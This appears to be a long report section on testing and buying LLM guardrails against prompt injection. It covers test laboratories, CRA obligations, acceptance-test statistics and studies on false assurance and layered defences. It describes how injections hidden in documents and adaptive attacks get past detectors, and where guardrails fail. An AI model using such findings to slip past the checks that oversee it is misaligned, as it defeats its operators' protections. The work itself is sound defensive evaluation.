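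The validators in the Guardrails Hub are too varied for a single accuracy standard. Marketplaces may show an accuracy figure, as AWS does for Protect AI's classifier, but the product's maker supplies it.

Model cards, in which makers describe a model and its training, often include test results. But the maker chooses the test texts, and outsiders can seldom rule out overlap between those texts and the training data because, as Liu found, few makers disclose enough about that data.

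Independent directories are more useful for checking who owns a guardrail product and whether it is still maintained than for judging how good its detection is. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) lists 17 products and checks each entry against the maker's website, GitHub or another public source. It reports that work on LLM Guard and Vigil has stopped, and that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Guardrails AI. All 17 entries are labeled "Lab: pending", which suggests that the directory has no lab results for any of them yet.

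*Защита ИИ в корпоративной среде (AI Firewall/AI Secure Gateway) 2026* (2026), a ranking by the Russian trade publication CNews, scores products on protective functions, logging, performance and support. Its criteria include how quickly the maker responds to critical incidents and whether it has test results for a load of 10,000 requests a day. A fast, well-supported product could do well on those criteria even if its detector were poor.

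Companies that sell hosted guardrails may have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over the data it handles. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Either is reassuring to buyers, because the company will receive every message their application's users send. But the auditors do not run the guardrail on test texts, so a company could have both and still sell a guardrail that barely works.

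| Check | What it examines | Does it test detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | malware and hijacked projects | no |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | development practice and upkeep | no |
| OpenSSF badge | maintainers' answers about their own project | no |
| Validator hub or marketplace | varies, with no common accuracy standard | not reliably |
| Model card | whatever the maker chose to report | often, by the maker |
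| Directory | features, ownership and upkeep | no |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | how a company protects data and manages security | no |
| Test laboratory | responses to attacks and harmless texts | yes |

### Laboratories that test guardrails

In March 2026, NSS Labs (2026), a company that tests security products, wrote that guardrails had not yet been independently validated through standardised tests. It was announcing its own testing programme, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Researchers had already published independent comparisons such as BELLS, but laboratories had no standard method to apply to each new product.

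In April, NSS Labs (2026) released a method for testing guardrails that covers eight areas, such as prompt injection and the security of tool calls, with hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Makers do not see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. NSS Labs tests each product against the features its maker documents and does not plan to declare a single winner, so buyers will have to check what each result covers. According to a press release from NSS Labs (2026), it worked with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, to write two earlier papers for buyers. NSS Labs does not appear to have published any test results by early December 2026.

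A rival laboratory, SecureIQLab, has published a more detailed plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). It sets out 32 scenarios, eight of which test for false positives. The harmless texts include security training material that discusses prompt injection, long documents, and 16-digit numbers that are not card numbers. These are sensible choices, because detectors in earlier tests often flagged harmless texts about security. But the plan does not give the number of texts in each scenario, so buyers cannot tell how precise the false-positive rates will be.

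SecureIQLab sets up each product with the maker's recommended defaults, which is how many customers will use it. It considered 18 commercial products for the test, including Lakera Guard and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, but no free libraries, so developers who use NeMo Guardrails or Presidio will learn nothing directly from the results.

Buyers will also need to read the scores carefully, because products that perform differently can score the same. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it blocks the attack without logging it, and 25% if it only logs it. A product that blocks every attack but logs none would therefore score 75%, as would one that blocks and logs three-quarters of attacks and misses the rest. A buyer who mainly wants attacks stopped would be much better off with the first product.

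SecureIQLab says that it funds the test itself and that participation does not affect scores. It does sell makers the right to use their results in marketing. Makers cannot withdraw just because they scored badly, but the laboratory can withhold a result and list the product as "Tested, not published" if it decides that publication would not serve the public interest. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in a public register of tests, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. No comparative results seem to have appeared by early December.

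In China, a laboratory of the national electronics standards institute announced its first results for "AI firewalls" in September 2026. According to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), a Huawei product met an industry standard, T/CCIA006-2026. The article is promotional and gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. It describes a network firewall that uses AI to find malicious traffic and does not mention checking prompts sent to a language model, so an "AI firewall" certificate may not apply to a guardrail.

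### Marketing claims and disclaimers

F5 advertises that its guardrails raised "LLM security effectiveness from 19% to 97%" when added to its web-security product. The claim appears on a TechTarget page, *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026), where buyers can download a SecureIQLab evaluation. The page does not define effectiveness or give a false-positive rate. If SecureIQLab used the scoring in its 2026 plan, the 97% figure combines blocking and logging and is not a detection rate.

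Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* reports that 83% of the defences claimed for AI agents have no public evidence to support them. Adversa AI is a security vendor, and it rated agents rather than guardrail products, so the figure is only a rough guide to this market.

Makers are more cautious in their licences and documentation. Protect AI, NVIDIA and Microsoft decline to promise there that their free libraries will suit a particular application or catch everything. Guardrails AI's claim to lead every category of its own index only ranks it against the other detectors tested, and the best detector in a test can still miss many attacks.

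The warnings are more useful to a buyer than the slogans because they are right that suitability has to be tested on the buyer's own application. A paying customer may be able to negotiate a firmer promise, such as a maximum false-positive rate on an agreed set of texts, but a developer who installs a free library normally gets no such promise.

Testers disclaim responsibility too. SecureIQLab provides its plan "with all faults" and makes readers solely responsible for checking its accuracy before they act on it. A buyer who relies on a maker's claim about a laboratory's score may therefore have no clear remedy if the guardrail fails.

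### Purchasing guidance

Many products and tests refer to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025), a list of risks published by a non-profit security organisation. According to SecureIQLab's summary, the list includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain compromise and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs). The list helps buyers avoid overlooking a type of risk. But it sets no pass mark, so a claim that a product "covers the OWASP Top 10" could mean only that the product has some feature for each risk.

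The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and applies to AI systems in general. Buyers can use it to organise their questions, but it does not certify products. In SecureIQLab's scoring, a product can earn administration marks by producing reports that match OWASP and NIST documents. Those marks show how easily a customer can document compliance, not how many attacks the product stops.

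*Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, a June 2026 draft from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), also states that regulatory compliance "should not replace empirical protection testing". AMTSO brings together security companies and testers.

Under recital 13 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, member states should consider the Act's security requirements and the manufacturer's ability to manage cyber threats effectively when they buy products covered by the Act. Under the same recital, any public or private buyer can set stricter requirements for its own purchases. A city council could therefore write a maximum false-positive rate into its contract for a guardrail, but the Act does not oblige it to.

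### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours, and further deadlines follow at 72 hours and 14 days, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reports go to national incident-response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

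The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to look to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that runs only on the provider's machines. The Act therefore covers a guardrail library that a company sells, but usually not a purely hosted guardrail, even if both use the same detector. A separate EU law on network security applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

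The Act treats free software more lightly. Publishing it without making money from it is not a commercial activity under the Act, even if releases are regular. The Act also creates a role for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* limits the role to legal persons, such as companies and foundations, that also ensure the software's viability. According to Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*, stewards must document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. They cannot put the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software.

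The table applies these rules to typical guardrail suppliers. The roles are based on Orrick's description of the Commission's guidance, and a court could decide differently.

| Supplier | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells a library | manufacturer | meet the security requirements and handle vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years |
| Company with a paid version and a free one | manufacturer of the paid version, steward of the free one | for the free version, a documented security policy |
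| Individual who publishes a free library | outside the Act | none |
| Company that sells a product containing a free library | manufacturer of the whole product | check the library and handle its vulnerabilities |
| Provider of a purely hosted guardrail | usually outside the Act | none under this Act |

A maker that gives its software away can still count as a manufacturer if it uses that software to make money from other products or services. A free library that steers users towards its maker's paid hosted checks might therefore give the maker a manufacturer's full duties. Selling optional support or training does not trigger those duties.

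These rules largely exclude abandoned libraries. A company that has stopped supporting a free library probably doesn't count as a steward, because the definition requires sustained support. By the time most duties apply, Palo Alto Networks may therefore owe nothing under the Act to developers who still use the free LLM Guard.

### A free library inside a paid product

Suppose a company sells a desktop writing assistant in the EU and includes LLM Guard to filter prompts. As the assistant's manufacturer, the company must make sure that the assistant as a whole complies, but it does not become responsible for making LLM Guard comply as a separate product.

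The first step is due diligence on each component. The Act suggests looking for the CE marking, checking the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running additional security tests. LLM Guard would have no CE marking because it is free. Its update history would be a clear warning because releases have stopped. Only the additional tests could show how many attacks the detector misses.

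If the company uses LLM Guard anyway, it has to handle vulnerabilities in the library for as long as it supports the assistant, which is at least five years unless customers can expect to use the assistant for less time. When a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it should tell the maintainer and share any fix. LLM Guard's repository accepts no contributions, so the company would have to maintain its own copy, which can be expensive even though the library is free. The company may also have to pay compensation if missing security updates cause damage, because a related EU directive on defective products makes manufacturers liable even without fault.

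If the company offered the same assistant only as a website, the Act would usually not apply. That is a large exception, since many language-model applications are hosted.

The Act's requirements are technology-neutral and set no minimum detection rate, but a manufacturer may still have to test how well its guardrail works. It must assess the product's security risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, and Orrick explains that it cannot set that level by its own risk tolerance or by cost. Prompt injection is an obvious risk for an assistant that can read e-mails and send files. A manufacturer that relied on a guardrail to control that risk would have trouble defending the choice without knowing how many injections the guardrail stops. If no available measure is good enough, the manufacturer may have to redesign the assistant, for example by removing its ability to send files.

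Manufacturers must also test their products regularly throughout the support period and consider whether new threats call for new tests.

### An acceptance test

A buyer can do much of this testing before signing a contract. AMTSO wrote its draft guidelines for professional testers of products that protect AI agents, but most of the advice applies to any guardrail. The test below combines that advice with lessons from the published comparisons.

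A guardrail test should begin with the guardrail switched off, when every harmless task should finish and every attack should succeed. Otherwise the guardrail may get credit for the model's own refusals, as some guardrails did in the 2025 systematic review. AMTSO recommends repeating this check after the test, in case the model or a tool changed during it.

The buyer should then run the guardrail on the application's own harmless traffic. AMTSO advises including legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an authorised bulk export of records or a summary of a web page about security. The buyer should report the false-positive rate separately and, for an agent, also count how many whole tasks the guardrail stops.

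AMTSO's draft recommends recording, for each attack, whether the guardrail prevented the harm or only detected it. AMTSO would count a Guardrails AI check left on its log-only "noop" setting as detection without prevention. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the draft also recommends running each test several times and reporting the spread of results.

The seller should not see all the test texts. Check Point's *AI Agent Security Evaluation*, a guide for prospective customers, explains that buyers usually run evaluations together with the company, so the product gains new protections during the evaluation. This can improve the product for that customer, but it can also raise the score on the texts the company has seen without improving detection of anything else. To check for this, the buyer can share half the attacks, withhold the other half and compare the two detection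 rates at the end.

The buyer should also ask which datasets the maker used for training. The buyer can then tell which public benchmark scores to ignore and whether the detector was trained on texts similar in form to the buyer's own, which seems to have mattered a great deal for PIGuard. If the maker will not answer, the main evidence is how the detector performs on the buyer's private texts.

AMTSO's list of what to record includes the versions of the product and the model, the product's settings, and its place in the application. With this record, the buyer can repeat the test after every update. Hosted guardrails also need regular retests because their results can change without notice, as Lakera Guard's did between two runs of BELLS-O.

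Finally, the buyer needs a plan for replacing the product. Agent Security Index lists six of its 17 products as acquired or owned by a parent company, and a new owner may have different priorities. A contract can require notice before a service closes. For a free library, the best preparation is to call the guardrail through a small piece of the application's own code, so that developers can replace it without rewriting the rest. Keeping the test texts also helps the buyer choose a replacement.

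### How many harmless samples are enough

If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless texts, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean result is strong evidence against any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a guardrail raises no false alarms on 300 samples, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 0.99%. BELLS-O gives 1.3% for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which has a higher upper limit. A buyer who only wants to know whether the rate is too high can use the one-sided figure.

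A rule that allows no false alarms can fail good detectors. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag at least one of 300 harmless samples, and so fail, about 26% of the time. Allowing one false alarm in a larger sample is fairer. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed.

| False alarms in the test | Samples to support a rate below 1% | Samples to support a rate below 0.1% |
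|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,290 |

With 470 samples and one false alarm allowed, the same good detector would pass about 92% of the time. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would still pass only about 5% of the time. The buyer has to fix the sample size and the allowance before the test, because adding samples until a detector passes would make the confidence figure meaningless.

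The samples also have to be independent and typical. Three hundred messages from five customers, or 300 tool outputs in one format, contain much less information than 300 random messages from a month of traffic. For agents, sampling whole tasks is better. If the guardrail stops none of 300 harmless tasks, it probably stops fewer than 1% of harmless tasks overall, regardless of how its false alarms cluster within tasks.

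The same arithmetic applies to attacks. A detector that catches all 59 attacks in a test probably catches at least 95% of similar attacks. The result does not extend to attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

### CorrectGuard and traffic that nobody may read

Testing a guardrail on an application's own traffic requires a person to confirm which texts are harmless. Some companies cannot allow this because they have promised customers that no employee will read their messages. AMTSO also advises testers to use only synthetic or approved data. Without that check, a company can see what its guardrail decides but not whether the decisions are right.

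*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a separate model to predict whether a guardrail's decision on a text was correct. The model receives the text and the decision, learns from public texts with known labels, and needs no access to the guardrail's internals. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a hosted guardrail.

The team tested the idea on 13 public datasets, holding out one at a time to test the predictor on unfamiliar data. Three downloadable models stood in for closed guardrails. For the predictor, the team tried GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt, smaller models it had trained for the task, and simple classifiers. One classifier used only "fingerprints", coded versions of the texts meant to prevent people and other models from reading the originals. To make each fingerprint, the team removed personal data with Presidio, turned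 the text into a list of numbers, kept only each number's sign, and added noise.

The table shows how often the best version of each method correctly predicted whether the guardrail's decision was right. Always predicting that the decision is right would be correct as often as the guardrail itself.

| Guardrail | Assuming every decision is right | GPT-5.4 | Trained smaller model | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
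| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 results may mostly show that GPT-5.4 is a better detector than these guardrails. A guardrail makes one of two decisions, so a model that can detect a wrong decision can also produce the right one. A company that could afford to run GPT-5.4 on every text could use it as the guardrail. The method makes more sense for checking a sample of traffic, or for slow checks after the application has replied.

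Real traffic is also mostly harmless, unlike these datasets. With Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions improved on the guardrail's own accuracy for 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless texts.

Faulkner and colleagues do not recommend using the method to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. Even in the best case, the predictors' average confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a buyer could not use these scores to check a seller's promise of 95% accuracy.

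The scores are more useful for ranking decisions from most to least reliable. If a company accepted a 10% error rate, the best predictors would let it keep between 24% and 36% of a guardrail's decisions, depending on the guardrail. The rest could go to a stronger detector if privacy rules allow. With fingerprints alone, the company could keep 14% of decisions from one guardrail and less than 2% from the other two, so companies with the strictest privacy rules would get little from the method for now.

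## Surveys, experiments and incidents: do guardrails create false assurance?

A guardrail that catches some attacks can still make an application less safe if developers drop other precautions because they have installed it. Palo Alto Networks warned in *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) that "employing guardrails alone creates a false sense of security". The company sells a wider security platform, so the warning is also a sales argument.

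False assurance is confidence in a safeguard that exceeds what the safeguard delivers. Showing that guardrails do harm this way would require evidence that developers overestimate them and that this belief changes what they build or check. Overconfidence and lax security can also occur separately. A developer might believe that a detector catches 95% of attacks when it catches 60%, but still restrict what the agent can do, so the mistake would do little harm. Another might know the true figure but skip the security tests because of a deadline, which is neglect that a more accurate belief would not fix.

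### What developers and security staff believe

The best test of developers' beliefs would compare their estimates of their guardrail's detection rate with the rate measured on their own traffic. No published survey seems to have done this. Most measure general confidence and find it low. In a Lakera survey of 1,000 cybersecurity experts, only 5% had confidence in the measures protecting their generative AI applications, according to BetaNews' *GenAI adoption surges amid concerns about security*. Netskope (2026) found that 90% of respondents had increased their AI security budgets, yet 29% felt less secure than a year earlier. In a Check Point survey, 22% rated their web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites, as effective against prompt injection, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*.

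These figures are evidence against widespread overconfidence. But all three sponsors sell AI security, so they benefit from findings that companies are poorly protected, and Check Point now owns Lakera. Security experts may also be more sceptical than the application developers who install guardrail libraries. A more useful figure may be that 56% of respondents in the Check Point survey had no formal process for security-testing generative AI applications, or tested them only ad hoc. Those respondents probably have not measured how well their guardrails work.

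People also mean different things by "guardrail". In *The Governance Gap* (2026), the investment firm Georgian asked 252 technical decision makers at business-software companies, "Which AI guardrails does your organization currently have in place?" The most common answer was human approval (75%), followed by sandboxes (56%), which isolate a program from other systems. The listed options did not include content filters or injection detectors. So a respondent who trusts their "guardrails" may be thinking of a colleague who approves each action.

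A survey of 312 technology and security leaders, described in *The More Confident in AI Security, the More Likely Breached, Study Finds*, compared confidence with outcomes. Among those "extremely confident" in their AI security, 84% had experienced a confirmed incident, compared with 17% of those "not so confident". False assurance is one possible explanation, but there are others. Companies that use more AI have more to attack, and companies that monitor their systems closely discover more breaches and may have good reason to feel confident. The survey concerned AI identity breaches (presumably misuse of the accounts and credentials that AI systems use), which a guardrail library would not normally prevent.

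*Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 28 independent developers of AI agents in China, only one of whom had a background in security or privacy. The developers worried about harmful content and hallucinations but knew little about attacks on their systems. They relied almost entirely on improvised safeguards and passed part of the responsibility to their service providers. If they trusted something too much, it seems to have been the platform.

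Security staff do not always use the safeguards they recommend. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied people who monitor company networks for attacks. Nearly all participants suggested giving a language model relevant documents to reduce hallucinations, but only one reported doing it. Some recommended running models on the company's own machines but used commercial cloud models themselves. Asking people which safeguards they favour is therefore a poor way to find out what protects their applications.

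A detector's scores could also mislead developers who read them as probabilities. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested LLM Guard's prompt-injection classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and reports that they classified the attacks they missed as harmless with at least 99% confidence. Biswas set the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack had to score below 0.028, which makes the high confidence less surprising. Better evidence of a problem is that the larger Prompt Guard gave harmful instructions hidden in documents an average score of only about 0.09, even counting the ones it caught. A low score from such a detector is weak evidence that a document is safe.

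### Evidence from coding assistants

No published experiments appear to have tested whether installing a guardrail changes what developers build. The closest evidence, which applies only by analogy, comes from programmers who use AI and concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

*The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code* (2025) cites a study in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The study measured both confidence and security, and the results fit the pattern expected from false assurance. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) reports that developers sometimes accept a model's suggestions with less checking than in traditional development. One participant in *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a survey on language models in software engineering, defined trust as submitting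 generated code for review "without feeling the need to verify the code in advance". In the same survey, 60% of participants struggled to distinguish trust from trustworthiness or did not recognise the distinction.

Security tools are a closer analogy because, like guardrails, they check somebody else's work. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes "security overestimation" when people judge code with a single analysis tool. Code that passes one tool can still contain flaws that the tool does not check for.

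Relying on a tool does not always mean overrating it, though, as many people seem to keep using tools they know are flawed. According to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, a survey by the SANS Institute, a training company, found that active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while the share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%.

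The comparison with coding assistants is also limited in an important way, because a programmer can read the assistant's code and may notice a mistake, while a missed attack usually leaves nothing for the developer to see. This could make overconfidence in guardrails worse. But a developer who looks for a guardrail already knows that attacks are possible, and may be more careful than average.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which developers build the same e-mail agent, a random half of them with a guardrail installed, and the researchers count how many in each group restrict what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes ways of building agents that greatly reduce the risk, precautions that an overconfident developer might skip. If 60% of developers without a guardrail took such precautions and 40% of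 those with one did, a study with about 100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could receive the guardrail along with its measured detection rate, to test whether accurate information solves the problem.

### RealHarm and later incidents

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked whether existing guardrails would have caught real failures. The team, from the AI-testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which all or a significant part of the conversation was public. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust. The team also made a safe version of each conversation by having GPT-4o redraft the chatbot's replies and then editing them by hand.

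The study tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models on both sets. Its "false-positive rate" is the share of flagged conversations that were safe, so the table instead gives the share of safe conversations that were flagged, calculated from the study's counts.

| System | Failures flagged | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
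| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
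| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

Of the ten, LLM Guard caught the most failures, but it flagged half the safe conversations, which would make it unusable in most chatbots at those settings. Azure's service looks much better if false alarms matter.

The general-purpose models had an advantage because the team gave them a list of hazards drawn from these same incidents. Specialised systems that could not read whole conversations also had an advantage. The team counted a failure as caught if the system flagged any message, including the user's, but checked only the chatbot's replies in the safe versions, so these systems' false-alarm rates would probably be higher in use. With 68 cases, the 95% interval for LLM Guard's detection rate runs from about 65% to 85%, and Le Jeune and colleagues advise against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

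Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of the incidents, and a moderation system without access to the facts cannot be expected to catch them. Only 15% of the incidents came from intentional abuse. If a company installs a jailbreak detector and tells its managers that the chatbot "has guardrails", they could wrongly believe the chatbot is protected against the most common failure, even if the detector works perfectly.

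RealHarm cannot show how much harm guardrails prevent, because the incidents they prevent do not become public. Its records also omit whether a guardrail was running at the time of each incident.

Georgian's survey comes closer to answering that question. In it, 55% of respondents reported at least one AI-related incident in the past year and only 6% had no guardrails, so at least 49% had guardrails and reported an incident. The most common incident was a hallucination that caused a business error (40%), while 14% reported prompt injection or a jailbreak. This overlap does not show that the guardrails failed, because some companies may have added them after an incident. Georgian also states that its figures do not imply causality.

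### Whether an imperfect layer still helps

The strongest reply to the worry about false assurance is that a guardrail doesn't have to be perfect to be useful as an additional layer of defense. OWASP and Microsoft's security response team both recommend layered controls against prompt injection, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026).

Suppose that a guardrail misses 20% of attacks and that 10% of attacks work on the model behind it. If the two fail independently, only 2% of attacks succeed (20% × 10%). If every attack that works on the model also gets past the guardrail, 10% succeed, the same as with no guardrail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same multiplication rule, also on the condition of independence, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

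Cases in between depend on the correlation between the two kinds of failure. If *m* is the guardrail's miss rate, *a* the share of attacks that fool the model and *φ* the correlation, then

share of attacks that succeed = *ma* + *φ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*a*(1 − *a*)).

In the example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 2% to 5.6%.

Engineers have reason to expect some correlation between failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's test of programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models trained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs.

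For several 2026 studies, the table compares the share of attacks or dangerous actions that got past both layers with the share expected if the layers failed independently.

| Layers | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one LLM judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| LLM Guard's classifier and Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) and Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 25% |
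| AgentShield and GPT-4o-mini | at least 16% | 2.3% |

The first two rows come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, in which Yang (2026) tested 174 fixed rules and four LLM judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The two judges in the second row each missed 10.5% of these actions when used alone, and adding the second halved the misses. If they had failed independently, it would have cut the misses by about nine-tenths. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. By Yang's stricter count, which does not credit a judge for referring an action to a person, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to about two. A team with one judge and no rules would therefore probably gain more from adding rules than from adding a second judge.

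Yang's rules did well partly because their developers had added patterns after seeing some of the test cases. On a separate set of cases about cloud systems, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Even a fully independent layer that misses half of all attacks lets through about half of those the other layer misses.

The next two rows come from Biswas, who ran 210 injections hidden in documents against small open models and compared the ones that worked with the ones each detector missed. The detectors were no better at catching the attacks that worked than the ones that didn't. Biswas presents this as a weakness, but the multiplication rule assumes exactly this, so the result supports the case for layers. Prompt Guard cut successful attacks from 41% to 25%.

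LLM Guard's classifier cut successful attacks to 26%, but at the same threshold it flagged 40% of harmless documents and only 32% of the attacks. Blocking 40% of documents at random would have stopped more attacks. Random blocking is also completely independent of the model's mistakes, so independence alone does not make a guardrail useful.

*AgentShield* (2026) describes a system that plants decoys, such as fake tools, and raises an alarm when an agent falls for them. It flagged only 26% to 37% of all attempted attacks but 91% to 100% of those that succeeded on commercial models, a much higher rate than if detection were independent of attack success. The overall rate is misleadingly low because the system can only detect attacks that the model acts on. It also raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, though these used only one model.

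The dependence can also run the other way. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five research methods for detecting injections from a model's internal activity. On one model, a method trained to detect the presence of an injection had an AUC of 0.90 for attacks that failed but 0.64 for attacks that worked. A method that measures how far the model's attention has shifted from its original instructions had an AUC of 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. A model that recognises an injection may both refuse it and give a strong signal to the first kind of detector, which would then mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway. None of the five methods is a guardrail library, but the result shows why a detection rate over all attacks can be a poor measure of what a layer adds.

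None of these tests had an attacker who adjusted to the guardrail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran adaptive tests on two older open models. Attacks on one of the models succeeded 57% of the time against six weaker safeguards combined, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. The estimate for the combination, based on attacking each safeguard separately, was 47%, so the extra layers helped less than half as much as estimated.

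In this test, a guard model, which classifies prompts and responses, was far better than the other six safeguards, and using it alone was a much better choice than using all seven. By itself, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six lowered this only to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 26% to 83%. A second kind of attack still got past the guard model 19% of the time.

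The reply is therefore right about many ordinary attacks, provided that the new layer works differently from the existing ones and detects attacks better than chance. It also depends on the other layers staying in place, and false assurance may lead a developer to drop one. Suppose that asking users to confirm risky actions would stop 80% of the attacks that fool the model. In the example above, confirmation alone leaves 2% of attacks successful. Adding the guardrail cuts this to 0.4% if all failures are independent. Using the guardrail instead of confirmation leaves 2% if the failures are independent and up to 10% if they are not.

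### When false alarms weaken the guardrail

A team can also lose protection because it trusts a guardrail too little. Several popular detectors stop more than half of an agent's harmless tasks, and a team using one will probably raise the threshold or turn the check off. Kumar and colleagues conclude that stronger guardrails often make applications less usable. In the Check Point survey, 71% of respondents reported increased false positives from their existing web application firewalls.

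Nobody seems to have measured how often teams loosen or disable guardrails for this reason. The clearest documented case is Equalify, which openly turned off some of Presidio's recognisers.

Raising a threshold is harder to notice and can remove most of a detector's value. In Liu's test on tool outputs, PIGuard missed almost every injection once the threshold was high enough to limit false alarms to 1%. If a team raised the threshold to stop complaints, the guardrail would still be installed, and managers who saw fewer alarms might conclude that attacks had become rarer. Rerunning a saved set of attacks after every threshold change would reveal the loss.
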